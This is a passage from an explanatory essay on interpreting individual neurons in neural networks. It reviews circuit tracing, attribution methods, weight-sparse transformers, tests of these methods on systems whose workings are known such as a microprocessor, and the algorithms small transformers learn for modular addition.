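Vocabulary projection treats a vector written in an early layer as if the model were about to turn it into a prediction, but later layers may transform it first. ROTATE's channels in Llama passed the faithfulness test about 50% of the time in layers 4 and 8 and 71% of the time in layer 18, although in Gemma the rate hardly changed with depth. Early projections can still be meaningful, since Geva and colleagues' annotators found concepts in every layer of GPT-2. But a recognisable list of tokens is not evidence that the neuron changes those tokens' probabilities. The same caution applies to the "weather" neuron's scores, which come from layer 5 of a very large model.

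A neuron's weights also allow for many situations, and only running the model on text shows which of them occur. Gerstner and Schütze examined a depletion neuron in the last layer of OLMo-7B whose weights suggest that it removes "again" from the prediction. Its two read vectors are nearly opposite (cosine −0.72), so its activation should rarely be positive. In real text it often was, usually on punctuation before words like "meanwhile" or "instead". Perhaps the neuron keeps the model from predicting "again" in these places, since it is similar in meaning to those words. After "once", where "again" is a likely continuation, the gate was slightly negative, the activation changed sign, and the neuron made "again" more likely.

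Projection also leaves out effects that pass through later layers, which can be most of what a neuron does. *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2024) studies a model that represents images and text as vectors in a shared space. Its feed-forward layers contribute nearly the same thing directly to the output for every image, so projecting the write weights reveals little about how neurons help distinguish images. Ablating a neuron also captures its indirect effects, but later layers may compensate for the loss.

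They therefore isolated one set of routes, from a neuron through each later attention head and straight to the output. For an image $I$, the neuron's effect along these routes is

$$\phi(I) = \sum_{h}\sum_{i} \big(a_i(I)\,\alpha_{h,i}(I)\big)\,\big(P\,W_h\,w_{\text{out}}\big)$$

Here $a_i$ is the neuron's activation at position $i$ in the image, and $\alpha_{h,i}$ is how much head $h$ attends to that position. $W_h$ is the matrix that the head applies to what it copies, and $P$ maps the result to the output space. The right-hand bracket is a vocabulary projection with an extra step for the head, and it depends only on weights. Computing the left-hand bracket requires running the model.

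When Gandelsman and colleagues replaced these effects with their averages for all neurons in layer 9, the model's accuracy on ImageNet fell to 29.6%. Replacing the neurons' activations with their averages, which lets later layers compensate, left it at 52.3%. They also found that each neuron's effect mattered for less than 2% of images and that a single direction in the output space approximated it well, so they could describe each neuron by the words closest to its direction. Some neurons combined unrelated concepts, such as ships and cars, and they used these combinations to generate images that CLIP misclassified.

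The formula uses the attention weights $\alpha_{h,i}$ from the original run, so it misses neurons that act by changing where a head attends, such as those that switch heads on or off in GPT-2 medium. Gurnee and colleagues found these neurons by comparing their write weights with the weights that determine how much a head attends to the first token. In this comparison, one neuron in layer 4 scored highly for a head in layer 5. When they deleted the neuron's contribution from that head's input alone, the head attended less to the first token and its output became larger. Neither the neuron's token scores nor its route through the head's output would have revealed this effect. To find it, the researchers had to know which head to examine and which of its weights to use.

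## Tracing a neuron's place in a whole circuit

Circuit analysis follows a neuron's connections both upstream and downstream instead of checking one later component at a time, so it can address all four questions about the neuron together. Some of the most detailed work of this kind is on ten neurons in an image classifier.

### The curve detectors of InceptionV1

Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020), in *Curve Detectors*, studied ten neurons in layer 3b, an early layer of InceptionV1. Each neuron is a channel that responds to curved lines and edges in one orientation, and together the ten cover most orientations. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, give seven arguments that these neurons really detect curves:

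| Evidence | Finding | Question it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Feature visualisation | Images built to activate the neurons reliably contain curves | Which inputs activate the neuron? |
| Dataset examples | Strong activations come from curves, moderate ones from flatter or misaligned curves | Which inputs activate the neuron? |
| Synthetic curves | Drawn curves activate each neuron near the expected orientation | Which inputs activate the neuron? |
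| Tuning | As an image rotates, one neuron's activation fades and the next one's grows | Which inputs activate the neuron? |
| Upstream weights | The weights from earlier curve detectors form the shape of a curve | How do upstream parts produce the activation? |
| Downstream use | Later detectors of circles, spirals and 3D curvature read from the curve detectors | What does it write, and what do downstream parts do with it? |
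| Hand-written replacement | Neurons with hand-set weights respond to curves much as the originals do | Is the upstream explanation enough to produce the activation? |

Four of the seven address only which inputs activate the neurons, but each makes up for weaknesses in the others. Many of the images that most activate neuron 3b:379 show clocks, so its top examples might suggest the label "clock". Drawings can show a curve without a clock, which separates the two features, just as setting $x_3$ independently separated the toy neurons $h$ and $g$. Simple drawn curves raised the neuron's activation as much as 24 standard deviations above its average, and their colour made little difference. The neuron also responded to an angle when one of its sides lay along the preferred curve, and the response grew as the researchers rounded the corner. However, tiny changes in a drawing's orientation or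 curvature could change the activation by several standard deviations.

The dataset examples covered the neuron's whole activation range. Without seeing the activations, Cammarata sorted more than 800 images into curves, imperfect curves, curves in the wrong orientation and images with no curve. Almost all strong activations came from curves, but strong activations were very rare, and most curves seemed to produce a weak activation or none. Cammarata and colleagues therefore weighted each image by its activation to estimate roughly how much it contributed to the neuron's output. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves together accounted for 55% of the output.

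They attributed the rest to labelling errors and noisy images. When they visualised the earlier neurons responsible for an activation, many images turned out to contain faint curves that the labeller had missed. This is plausible, but those earlier neurons include curve and line detectors, so the visualisations may readily show curves. There is strong evidence that curves activate the neuron, but weaker evidence that nothing else contributes much to its output.

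#### Upstream and downstream weights

A neuron in layer 3b reads the activations of the previous layer over a small patch of the image. For a neuron with a 5-by-5 patch, the activation at position $p$ is

$$a(p) = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(b + \sum_i \sum_d W_{i,d}\, a_i(p + d)\Big)$$

Here $i$ runs over the earlier neurons and $d$ over the 25 places in the patch, so the weights $W_{i,d}$ for one earlier neuron form a small picture. If that neuron detects simpler curves in a similar orientation, the picture is a curve of positive weights surrounded by zero or slightly negative ones. The later neuron sums evidence for a matching piece of curve at each point along that curve. Earlier detectors for the opposite orientation have negative weights along the same path, so they inhibit the later neuron.

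This is a mechanism of the sort that Machamer, Darden and Craver describe, with a named activity at each step. But the explanation depends on correct labels for the earlier neurons. Olah (2020), *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, uses feature visualisations as the neurons' "variable names", and the weights make sense only once the neurons at both ends have names. Olah and colleagues also do not understand the role of many smaller weights.

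InceptionV1 has no residual stream, so a neuron passes its activation to the next layer, and the weights connecting it to later neurons serve as its write weights. Curve detectors feed detectors of circles, spirals and three-dimensional shapes, arranged as one would expect. This traces their output to the next layer but not to the class scores. In his slides, Olah reports a test on a different circuit that does reach the classification. Removing a detector of right-facing heads and necks made the network misclassify right-facing animals.

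#### What the replacement test added

People who read a neuron's weights may find a convincing pattern but miss something the neuron needs to work. To test their explanation of curve detectors, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues wrote a small Python program that filled in the weights of hundreds of neurons over five layers, ending with the detectors. *Curve Circuits* (2021) reports that the resulting neurons approximated the real ones across a range of radii and orientations. The hand-written network has around 50,000 parameters and, unlike the original, handles changes in colour and texture poorly.

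The replacement shows that the proposed algorithm is sufficient to detect curves. The other six arguments do not establish this, because each is based on either the neuron's responses or one set of connections. The replacement does not show that the original network uses only this algorithm, and matching responses to drawn curves does not test whether later layers could use the replacement neurons instead of the originals.

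Cammarata and colleagues expected to spend a week on the curve detectors but spent months. According to Olah, the team examined about 10,000 neurons, mostly in InceptionV1, and understood about 3,000 quite well. Polysemantic neurons are especially difficult because, if two connected neurons have five meanings each, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections. The ten curve-detector neurons also leave gaps in the range of orientations, and *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) used sparse autoencoders to find curve detectors that do not correspond to single neurons.

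### Finding the neurons behind a behaviour

Nobody can trace all the connections of a large language model by hand, so researchers usually start from one behaviour and search for the neurons that contribute to it. Arora, Wu and colleagues did this for subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026). They used pairs of prompts that differ in whether the subject is plural or singular, such as "The parents" and "The parent". The metric $m$ is the score of the correct verb form minus the score of the other form, which for "The parents" is "are" minus "is". Some prompts put another noun between the subject and the verb, as in "The athlete that the managers like", which should continue with "does".

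An attribution score estimates how much of the metric a neuron accounts for. If $v(x)$ is its activation on the original prompt and $v(x')$ its activation on the altered one, then

$$\text{score}(v) = \big(v(x) - v(x')\big) \times \text{average of } \frac{\partial m}{\partial v}$$

The gradient $\partial m / \partial v$ is the rate at which the metric changes with the neuron's activation. A common method, integrated gradients, moves the activation in small steps from its altered value to its original value and averages the gradient over the steps. Unlike the gradient in activation maximisation, this gradient depends on the write weights and all later layers. In the three toy networks, a neuron that is active on one prompt and inactive on the other scores +2, 0 and −2, the same as its write weights.

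Arora and colleagues got better results from RelP, a method that needs only one gradient calculation. For each prompt, it treats certain quantities as fixed, including the attention weights and the normalisation divisor, which makes the rest of the model easier to approximate with linear operations. It also halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two signals, as in gated neurons, to stop the total score from growing from layer to layer. Because these quantities are fixed, the scores leave out any effect a neuron has by changing where a head attends or by changing the divisor, as GPT-2's head-switching neurons and entropy neurons do.

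#### Faithfulness and completeness

To test a set of high-scoring neurons, Arora and colleagues replace the activations of all the other neurons with their means and run the original model. If $C$ is the chosen set, $\overline{C}$ is the set of all other neurons, $M$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ is the model with every neuron at its mean, then

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)} \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{m(\overline{C}) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

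Each metric in these formulas is an average over prompts. Suppose the four measurements are as follows:

| Neurons that run normally | Metric | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All | 5 | |
| None | 1 | |
| Only those in the circuit | 4.6 | Faithfulness = 3.6/4 = 0.9 |
| All except those in the circuit | 1.4 | Completeness = 0.4/4 = 0.1 |

High faithfulness means that the circuit is nearly enough to produce the behaviour. Low completeness means that the neurons outside the circuit can do little without it, so a perfect circuit scores 0, despite the confusing name. Backup neurons can hide a single neuron's importance in an ablation, but this test would expose a backup outside the circuit, because it would keep the score high after the researchers removed the circuit.

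Each circuit came from 300 pairs of prompts and was tested on 40 others. About 100 neurons were enough to control the choice of verb, and about 200 neurons selected by RelP gave near-perfect faithfulness and completeness. The neuron circuits were about as small as circuits made of SAE features. Earlier comparisons had favoured SAEs partly because their "neurons" were the coordinates of a feed-forward layer's output rather than the activations inside the layer. Circuits made of output coordinates need to be about 100 times larger than circuits made of those activations.

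A list of the 200 neurons that matter leaves out how they work together, so it is not yet a mechanistic account. When Arora and colleagues started from the top 1,000 neurons and removed connections between them rather than the neurons themselves, they had to keep about 100,000 connections to get above 80% faithfulness, too many for anyone to read in a diagram. The nodes are feed-forward neurons, so the test also leaves the attention layers running, and those layers carry information about the subject to the position where the model predicts the verb.

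### From Dallas to Austin

Arora and colleagues then wrote 50 questions for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct that seem to require two steps, such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" A model could first identify the state as Texas and then recall that its capital is Austin. These prompts had no altered versions, so the researchers calculated attribution scores by comparing each neuron's activation with zero.

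For the Dallas question, 257 neurons passed the threshold. The researchers chose 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". To test a group, they multiplied its neurons' activations by a number $\alpha$. A value of 1 changes nothing, 0 removes the neurons' contribution, and a negative value reverses it.

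Changing five of the six groups changed the model's top answer in the way each group's name suggests. When the researchers suppressed the "Texas" neurons, the model gave another state's capital. This is good evidence for two separate steps, because we would not expect that answer from a model that went directly from Dallas to Austin. Changing the "state" group did not change the top answer, although its neurons also had high attribution scores. Other neurons may do the same job, or the scores may have overstated the group's importance.

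The highest-scoring neuron in the "say a capital" group was neuron 8079 in layer 23 (L23/N8079). Its negative activations were automatically described as occurring on the phrase "is" when referring to state capitals. (A gated neuron's activation can have either sign.) The description doesn't show whether the neuron promotes capitals or suppresses them, the way the "school" neuron in OPT suppresses what it is named after.

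Across all 50 questions, the researchers varied this neuron's activation from zero to twice its normal value and recorded the probabilities of the capital, the state and the city in the question. In most questions, changing only this neuron could switch the top answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas". So the neuron helps the model name the capital instead of the state it has already identified. The two descriptions are compatible if the answer starts with words like "The capital is", because the model then has to choose the next word right after "is".

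Huang and colleagues, by contrast, found no task in which swapping a single neuron's activation changed GPT-2 XL's answer. The choice of neuron probably explains part of the difference, since attribution selects neurons for their effect on the output. The type of intervention matters too. L23/N8079 may well have similar activations on all 50 questions, so swapping them could fail to reveal the neuron's contribution to naming a capital, whereas scaling them does reveal it.

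This partly answers each question about the neuron. The description covers its inputs, the attribution scores connect it to earlier neurons, and steering shows its overall effect on the answer. Steering does not show whether the neuron raises the scores of capital cities directly or acts through later neurons, such as those in the "say Austin" group.

### Attribution graphs built from replacement features

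Lindsey and colleagues (2025) had already found the six groups in a different model doing the same task, using a method that Ameisen and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Circuit Tracing*. The method replaces the model's feed-forward layers with a cross-layer transcoder, an auxiliary network trained to reproduce the layers' outputs from a large set of rarely active features. A transcoder imitates the computation between a layer's input and its output, which an SAE does not. An attribution graph then shows the features active on one prompt, with arrows for how much each contributes to the others and to the answer. According to Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism*, the aim is a sparse, interpretable description of the network's computation.

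Neurons in another model fell into the same six groups, which Arora and colleagues call striking. The match suggests that the groups are not just a product of the transcoder. But the researchers were trying to reproduce a known result, and they chose 23 of the 257 neurons by hand for their meaningful descriptions. The match would be more impressive if the groups had emerged from all 257. The steering experiments are stronger evidence.

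Transcoder features are often easier to label than neurons, but they only approximate the model's computation, and whatever they fail to reproduce goes into error terms that nobody can interpret. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a more specific problem in a small artificial model whose workings the researchers knew. The transcoder represented a multi-step computation as a sum of one-step computations, so its graph predicted the right outputs but hid the intermediate steps. For the Dallas question, an error like this could leave the Texas step out of the graph. The experiment does not show that this has happened in a real language model, and the result for the "Texas" neurons does not depend on a transcoder.

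The graphs also describe one prompt at a time, because weights between features can be misleading. An article in the online series Transformer Circuits Thread explains that features share a residual stream with far fewer dimensions than there are features. Two features that never interact on real data can therefore have a large weight between them. Someone who read a circuit from the weights alone might mistake these weights, which researchers call interference weights, for part of the mechanism.

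### Models with few connections

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, change the model instead of searching for better ways to interpret it. They train small transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Each neuron then has few connections, which makes the model less likely to spread a concept over many neurons.

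The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model must choose between two ways of continuing some code. For each task, a pruning algorithm searched for the smallest circuit that performed well when everything outside it was held at its mean activation. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary (dense) models with the same loss on general text. When they removed a circuit and left the rest of the model intact, performance on the task collapsed.

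In one task, the model has to close a string with the same type of quotation mark that opened it. The whole circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections, and works like this:

1. In the first feed-forward layer, neuron 985 is positive on any opening quotation mark. Neuron 460 is positive on a double mark and negative on a single one.
2. At the point where the string has to end, an attention head in layer 10 uses the signal from neuron 985 to find the opening mark.
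3. The head copies the signal from neuron 460 to the current position, where a positive value favours a double mark and a negative value a single one.

For neuron 460, this answers all four questions on the task. The neuron distinguishes two kinds of token, gets that distinction directly from their embeddings, and writes the result to the residual stream, where a particular attention head uses it to choose the closing mark. The label "double quotation marks" fits the neuron's highest activations but leaves out the negative half of the signal and the head that uses it.

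#### Predicting a mistake

Another circuit decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. An attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list. The average depends on length, so the explanation predicts that the model will fail on long lists. Suppose the signal is 1 at an open bracket and 0 elsewhere, and the threshold is 0.15:

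| Text so far | Open brackets | Tokens | Average | Model's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | One bracket (correct) |
| Short nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | Two brackets (correct) |
| Long nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | One bracket (wrong) |

Gao and colleagues found this error in the complete model, not only in the pruned circuit. They could also cause the opposite error by putting unmatched open brackets in a comment before a flat list. Dense models of similar ability made the long-list mistake too. A label such as "list depth" for the averaged signal would not have predicted any of these errors. This is the kind of result Craver says explanations are for, because the researchers had not used these conditions to find the circuit.

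#### The cost

The sparse models that provide this clarity need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of the same ability. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* reports that, at a fixed model size, setting more weights to zero makes circuits smaller but the model less capable. Increasing the model's size improves both circuit size and capability, but Gao and colleagues have not managed to keep circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They do not expect sparse models ever to match the most capable models.

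They therefore tried to connect a sparse model to a dense one by training "bridges" that translate between the two models' activations. In the sparse model, they changed a signal for the type of quotation mark from double to single, then translated that change into the dense model's activations. The dense model became much more likely to write a single mark. The effect was weaker in a second example, about when a line of code should end in a colon. These preliminary results suggest that a sparse model might help explain some behaviours of a model that people actually use.

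### How much a circuit leaves out

Even the clearest circuits cover only part of what their neurons do. The two neurons and two attention channels in the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. Only some of its nodes keep the same meaning on all kinds of code. The bracket circuit's six main channels have 283 connections, and Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could trace the circuit without examples from the task. They also chose the three circuits they studied by hand because those circuits seemed simple. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) gives more reason for optimism about the remaining connections. It reports that a substantial fraction of nonzero weights in sparse models have interpretable roles, far more than in dense ones, but also notes that a weight can contribute differently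 to different circuits.

A circuit's size also depends on what the researcher puts in place of the removed parts, so it isn't simply the number of nodes the model uses for a task. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the pruning experiments on three tasks in ordinary English. In one, the model had to choose "he" or "she" to match a name. About 10 nodes were enough when removed activations were set to zero, but Drori estimates that the circuit would have needed about 100 if they had been set to their mean.

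Four further results suggest that pruning can construct a mechanism that the model doesn't use:

- **A meaningless task.** Drori changed the correct answers to "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time.
- **A missing step.** In the original model, an attention head focused on the name. In the pruned pronoun circuit, the same head attended equally to every token, and the circuit worked only because the remaining signals were close to zero everywhere except on names.
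- **A change of meaning.** One node was positive on male names in the original model and negative on female names in the pruned one.
- **Different behaviour on new prompts.** In a task with two people, the correct pronoun matched the first person's gender. During pruning, the second person always had the opposite gender, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the opposite of the second person's gender. Many of the successful runs found circuits that failed when both people had the same gender, although the original model gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 81% on those prompts.

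In a comment on the post, another researcher suggests that this can happen because a large network has so many nodes that a search can find combinations whose removal causes errors that happen to cancel out. The normalisation step may also play a part, because it enlarges what remains in the residual stream, as it does in self-repair, so a few small contributions can decide the answer. When Drori kept the normalisation divisor at its original value, the circuits became much larger, but this did not fully solve the problem.

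These experiments set removed activations to zero, and Drori says that setting them to their mean might have given more faithful circuits. The experiments are therefore not direct evidence against the circuits of Gao and colleagues, who used the mean and predicted errors in the complete model. The criticism also applies less to methods based on attribution scores, because they do not adjust a circuit until it performs well. Drori expects attribution graphs to be more faithful for this reason but thinks someone should check. The circuits for subject-verb agreement did well on new sentences, but those sentences followed the same four templates, so a test like the one with two people of the same gender would still be useful. Several circuits may also fit the same behaviour equally well.

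The nodes in a circuit diagram still need names, and these often come from activations. For each Llama neuron, Arora and colleagues used whichever of 20 candidate descriptions best predicted the neuron's activations. In a circuit, a label also has to fit the neuron's connections and the effects of steering, so mistakes are easier to notice than in a list of top examples. But the labels also influenced which 23 of the 257 neurons went into the diagram, and they do not always explain a neuron's place in it. One neuron in the "say Austin" group is described as "words ending in 'un'", which does not explain why it would help the model write "Austin".

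## Trying the methods on systems whose workings are known

When a neuron's label doesn't fit its place in a circuit, as with the "words ending in 'un'" neuron, nobody has the right answer to check either against. Researchers do know, fully or mostly, how a few simpler systems work. Some are networks trained on tasks with known solutions, and one is a machine that people designed. On these systems, they can test whether a method gives the correct account of a component.

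### Bar detectors in a network that estimated curvature

Neuroscientists faced this problem long before researchers labelled neurons in language models. Since Kuffler's experiments in 1953, they have described a neuron by its receptive field, the pattern of input that drives it, or by its tuning curve, which plots its response against one property of the input. They hoped to infer the whole computation from many such descriptions.

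In *Network model of shape-from-shading*, Lehky and Sejnowski (1988) trained a network to estimate the curvature of simple surfaces from their shading. Its units developed receptive fields surprisingly similar to those of neurons in the visual cortex that are commonly believed to detect edges or bars. Nobody had previously associated those neurons with shading.

A unit that reads three neighbouring pixels with weights of −1, 2 and −1 shows how this can happen:

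| What the pixels show | Brightness | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|
| A flat, evenly lit surface | 7, 7, 7 | 0 |
| A thin light bar on a dark background | 0, 2, 0 | 4 |
| A cylinder lit from the front | 6, 8, 6 | 4 |

This unit responds as strongly to the cylinder as it does to bars, so later units could use its output as evidence of curvature. An experimenter who tested it only with bars would call it a bar detector.

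Lehky and Sejnowski concluded that a neuron's function is difficult to deduce from its receptive field alone. Researchers also need to know its projective field, meaning its connections to neurons at later stages. In a transformer, a neuron's projective field starts with its write weights. The neurons in the three toy networks have the same receptive field but different projective fields, because their write weights are +2, 0 and −2.

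The experiment is limited because Lehky and Sejnowski knew the network's task in advance but not what each unit contributed to it. A unit in a network trained to estimate curvature might contribute little to the estimate. The result shows that the cortical neurons' receptive fields are compatible with more than one function, but not that the neurons compute curvature.

### Neuroscience on a microprocessor

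Engineers understand microprocessors at every level, from the flow of instructions down to single transistors, which are electronic switches. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, a chip used in early home computers and, in a nearly identical version, in an Atari games console. Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors were connected, accurately enough to run commercial games in simulation. Jonas and Kording treated three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the chip's behaviours.

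#### Lesions

They forced one transistor at a time to stay on and checked whether each game still got as far as drawing its first frame.

| Games that failed | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| All three | 1,560 |
| Two | 200 |
| One | 186 |
| None | 1,565 |

By the reasoning of many ablation studies, the 186 transistors whose removal stopped only one game could be given labels such as "*Donkey Kong* transistor". Jonas and Kording call this conclusion "grossly misleading", because the transistors perform simple functions, such as parts of an addition, that are not specific to any game.

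For example, a circuit that adds two one-bit numbers produces a carry signal when both are 1, as the toy neuron $h$ does. If only *Donkey Kong* needs that carry before its first frame, damage to the carry circuit will stop only *Donkey Kong*. The lesion correctly identifies a cause of the failure, but a fourth game might need the carry too, so the label depends on which games the experimenter chose. Jonas and Kording say their lesions would have been more informative if they could have controlled which code the chip was running, for instance by making it repeat one operation.

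#### Tuning curves

Jonas and Kording also counted how often each transistor switched on and plotted this rate against the brightness of the pixel most recently sent to the screen. A few transistors were strongly tuned to brightness, and some responded most at one particular level, as a neuron in the visual system might. They show five of these transistors and know from the chip's design that none is directly related to the pixel's brightness. They think the tuning probably reflects differences between stages of the game. If the chip runs different code when the screen is bright, many transistors' switching rates will correlate with brightness even though those transistors don't help set it.

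#### Methods that use many transistors at once

Some of the other methods produced correct results. When Jonas and Kording reduced the activity of all the transistors to six components, some components closely followed the chip's clock, and another followed the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. Both signals are important variables in the chip, but finding them does not explain how the chip processes information.

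One statistical method tests for influences between regions by checking whether past activity in one improves predictions of activity in another. It correctly found that the registers, which store numbers temporarily, affect the accumulator, a register that holds results. In *Pitfall*, however, it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers.

Jonas and Kording had the processor's complete wiring diagram, and an algorithm sorted its transistors into types by their connections, but they were still far from understanding the processor. By one standard they discuss, someone understands a part if they can describe its inputs, transformation and outputs accurately enough to replace it with an artificial one. The hand-written curve detectors in InceptionV1 come close to meeting that standard, at least for drawn curves.

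### Periodic neurons that add

Small networks trained on arithmetic are closer to the models that interpretability researchers want to understand. In modular addition, numbers wrap around as they do on a clock, so 10 + 3 = 1 modulo 12. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer with 512 ReLU neurons to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon memorised those pairs, but it got the other pairs right only after about 10,000 passes through the training set. Such delayed generalisation is called grokking.

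According to Nanda and colleagues, the trained network turns addition into rotation. Let $w = 2\pi k/113$ for some whole number $k$, called the frequency.

1. The embedding represents each number $a$ by $\cos(wa)$ and $\sin(wa)$, its position on a circle.
2. The attention and feed-forward layers combine the positions of $a$ and $b$ to get the position of their sum:

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$
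$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb)$$

3. The output weights give each possible answer $c$ a score of $\cos(w(a+b-c))$, which is highest when $c$ is correct.
4. The network adds up the scores for several frequencies.

On a 12-hour clock with $k = 1$, 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. The angles add up to 390°, which is the same position as 30°, where 1 is.

The fourth step is necessary because, with a single frequency, some wrong answer always scores almost as well as the right one. The network mainly uses the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. An answer that is 8 too high gets these scores:

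| Frequency | Correct answer | Answer 8 too high |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.998 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.990 |
| 41 | 1 | 0.819 |
| 42 | 1 | 0.986 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.418 |
| Total, if all count equally | 5 | 1.40 |

Frequency 14 can barely distinguish the two answers, but all five together separate them easily.

#### What one neuron contributes

Neuron 0's activation in this network rises and falls with frequency 42. If one input increases by one at a time, the activation completes a cycle about every 2.7 numbers. Its top-activating pairs would probably look arbitrary. Someone who noticed the cycle could accurately label the neuron "periodic with frequency 42" and still not know that the network was adding.

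Most of the neurons are like this. For 433 of the 512, sines and cosines of a single frequency, and products of two of them, explain more than 85% of the variance in the neuron's activation. The network gets $\cos(w(a+b))$ from a weighted sum over many neurons with the same frequency. For frequency 14, there are 44 such neurons.

Nanda and colleagues used vocabulary projection to find the weights in that sum. Each neuron in a group raises and lowers the scores of the possible answers in a wave at the group's frequency. These waves are built from ten patterns, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies. When the researchers combined the neurons' activations using the weights for each pattern, they got the sine or cosine of $w(a+b)$, with 93 to 98% of the variance explained.

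The activations alone would not have settled this. Adding the products in the first equation, instead of subtracting one from the other, gives $\cos(w(a-b))$. A group of neurons that supplied those products could serve either addition or subtraction, depending on how the output weights combined the products.

#### Checking the account

Nanda and colleagues then changed the network in ways that their account predicted would be harmless or harmful.

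| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| Replace the activations of the 433 neurons with their formulas | Loss rises by 3%, accuracy stays the same |
| Keep only the parts of the neurons' activations that follow $w(a+b)$ at the five frequencies | Loss falls by 77% |
| Remove the ten directions that the output weights read from the activations | Loss rises to 5.27 |
| Remove any one of the five frequencies from the output scores | Loss rises significantly |
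| Remove any other frequency from the output scores | No harm |

The original loss was about 0.00000024, so the percentage changes in the first two rows are tiny in absolute terms. The third row is more impressive because, without those ten directions, the network does worse than if it gave all 113 answers equal probability, which would produce a loss of 4.73.

These tests show that the formulas describe the activations well enough for the rest of the network to work, and that the output depends on the parts identified in the account. They don't explain how the feed-forward layer turns its inputs into activations of the right form.

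### The same circle, two algorithms

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two kinds of small transformer to add modulo 59. One used ordinary attention, and the other used fixed attention that always gave the two numbers equal weight. Both usually learned embeddings that placed the numbers on circles, so anyone who looked only at the embeddings might well have concluded that they used the same algorithm.

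The network with ordinary attention used the algorithm that Nanda and colleagues had described, which Zhong and colleagues call the Clock. The one with fixed attention used another, which they call the Pizza:

1. The embedding places each number on a circle, as in the Clock.
2. The network averages the two positions, which gives the point halfway between them.
3. The feed-forward layer doubles the angle of this point.
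4. The output weights compare the doubled angle with each possible answer.

Some pairs on a 12-hour clock show why this works. If 12 is at 0° and each hour adds 30°, then:

| Pair | Sum | Angle of the halfway point | Doubled angle | Distance from the centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 and 1 | 1 | 15° | 30° | 0.97 |
| 10 and 3 | 1 | 15° | 30° | 0.26 |
| 6 and 7 | 1 | 195° | 390°, the same as 30° | 0.97 |
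| 1 and 7 | 8 | none | none | 0 |
| 2 and 8 | 10 | none | none | 0 |

The first three pairs have the same sum, and their halfway points lie on one line through the centre. Doubling the angle brings all three to 30°, the position of 1. The last two pairs show the algorithm's weakness. When two numbers are directly opposite each other on the circle, their halfway point is the centre, whatever their sum. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but some nearly are.

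The scores for a possible answer $c$ are

$$\text{Clock: } \cos(w(a+b-c)) \qquad\qquad \text{Pizza: } \left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

The extra factor in the Pizza formula is the halfway point's distance from the centre. It makes the correct answer's score depend on the difference between the two numbers, and Zhong and colleagues found this dependence in the fixed-attention network but not in the other network. When they reduced the fixed-attention network's embedding to a single circle, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in its scores. The Clock formula explained about 75%, which could have seemed a reasonable fit without the Pizza formula for comparison.

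Gradients also distinguished the two networks. Zhong and colleagues calculated how an answer's score changes with each number's embedding. The Pizza averages the two embeddings, so the same change to either one has the same effect on the score, while the Clock multiplies parts of one by parts of the other. The average cosine similarity between the two gradients was 0.99 in the fixed-attention network and 0.33 in the other.

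Using several circles helps the Pizza with nearly opposite pairs, because two numbers that are opposite on one circle may not be opposite on another. The fixed-attention network was right on 32.8% of pairs with one circle and 91.4% with three. The ordinary network was right on every pair with three circles.

### How the feed-forward layer doubles an angle

Zhong and colleagues knew that the feed-forward layer doubled the angle because they had run it on every possible pair of inputs. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, point out that this treats the layer as a black box. They make the same criticism of an earlier paper by Nanda and colleagues, who wrote in their abstract that they "fully reverse engineer" the algorithm but described only what went into the layer and what came out, not how the neurons computed the output from the input.

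Yip and colleagues studied fixed-attention networks that use the Pizza. Each neuron works mainly at one frequency and has its own phase $\phi$, an angle that shifts where its wave peaks. They found that the phase of the wave a neuron writes is almost exactly twice the phase of the wave it reads. If $k$ now stands for the angle that one number covers on the circle, a neuron contributes the following to the score of answer $c$, apart from scaling factors:

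$$\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left[\cos\!\left(\tfrac{k}{2}(a+b)+\phi\right)\right]\cos(kc+2\phi)$$

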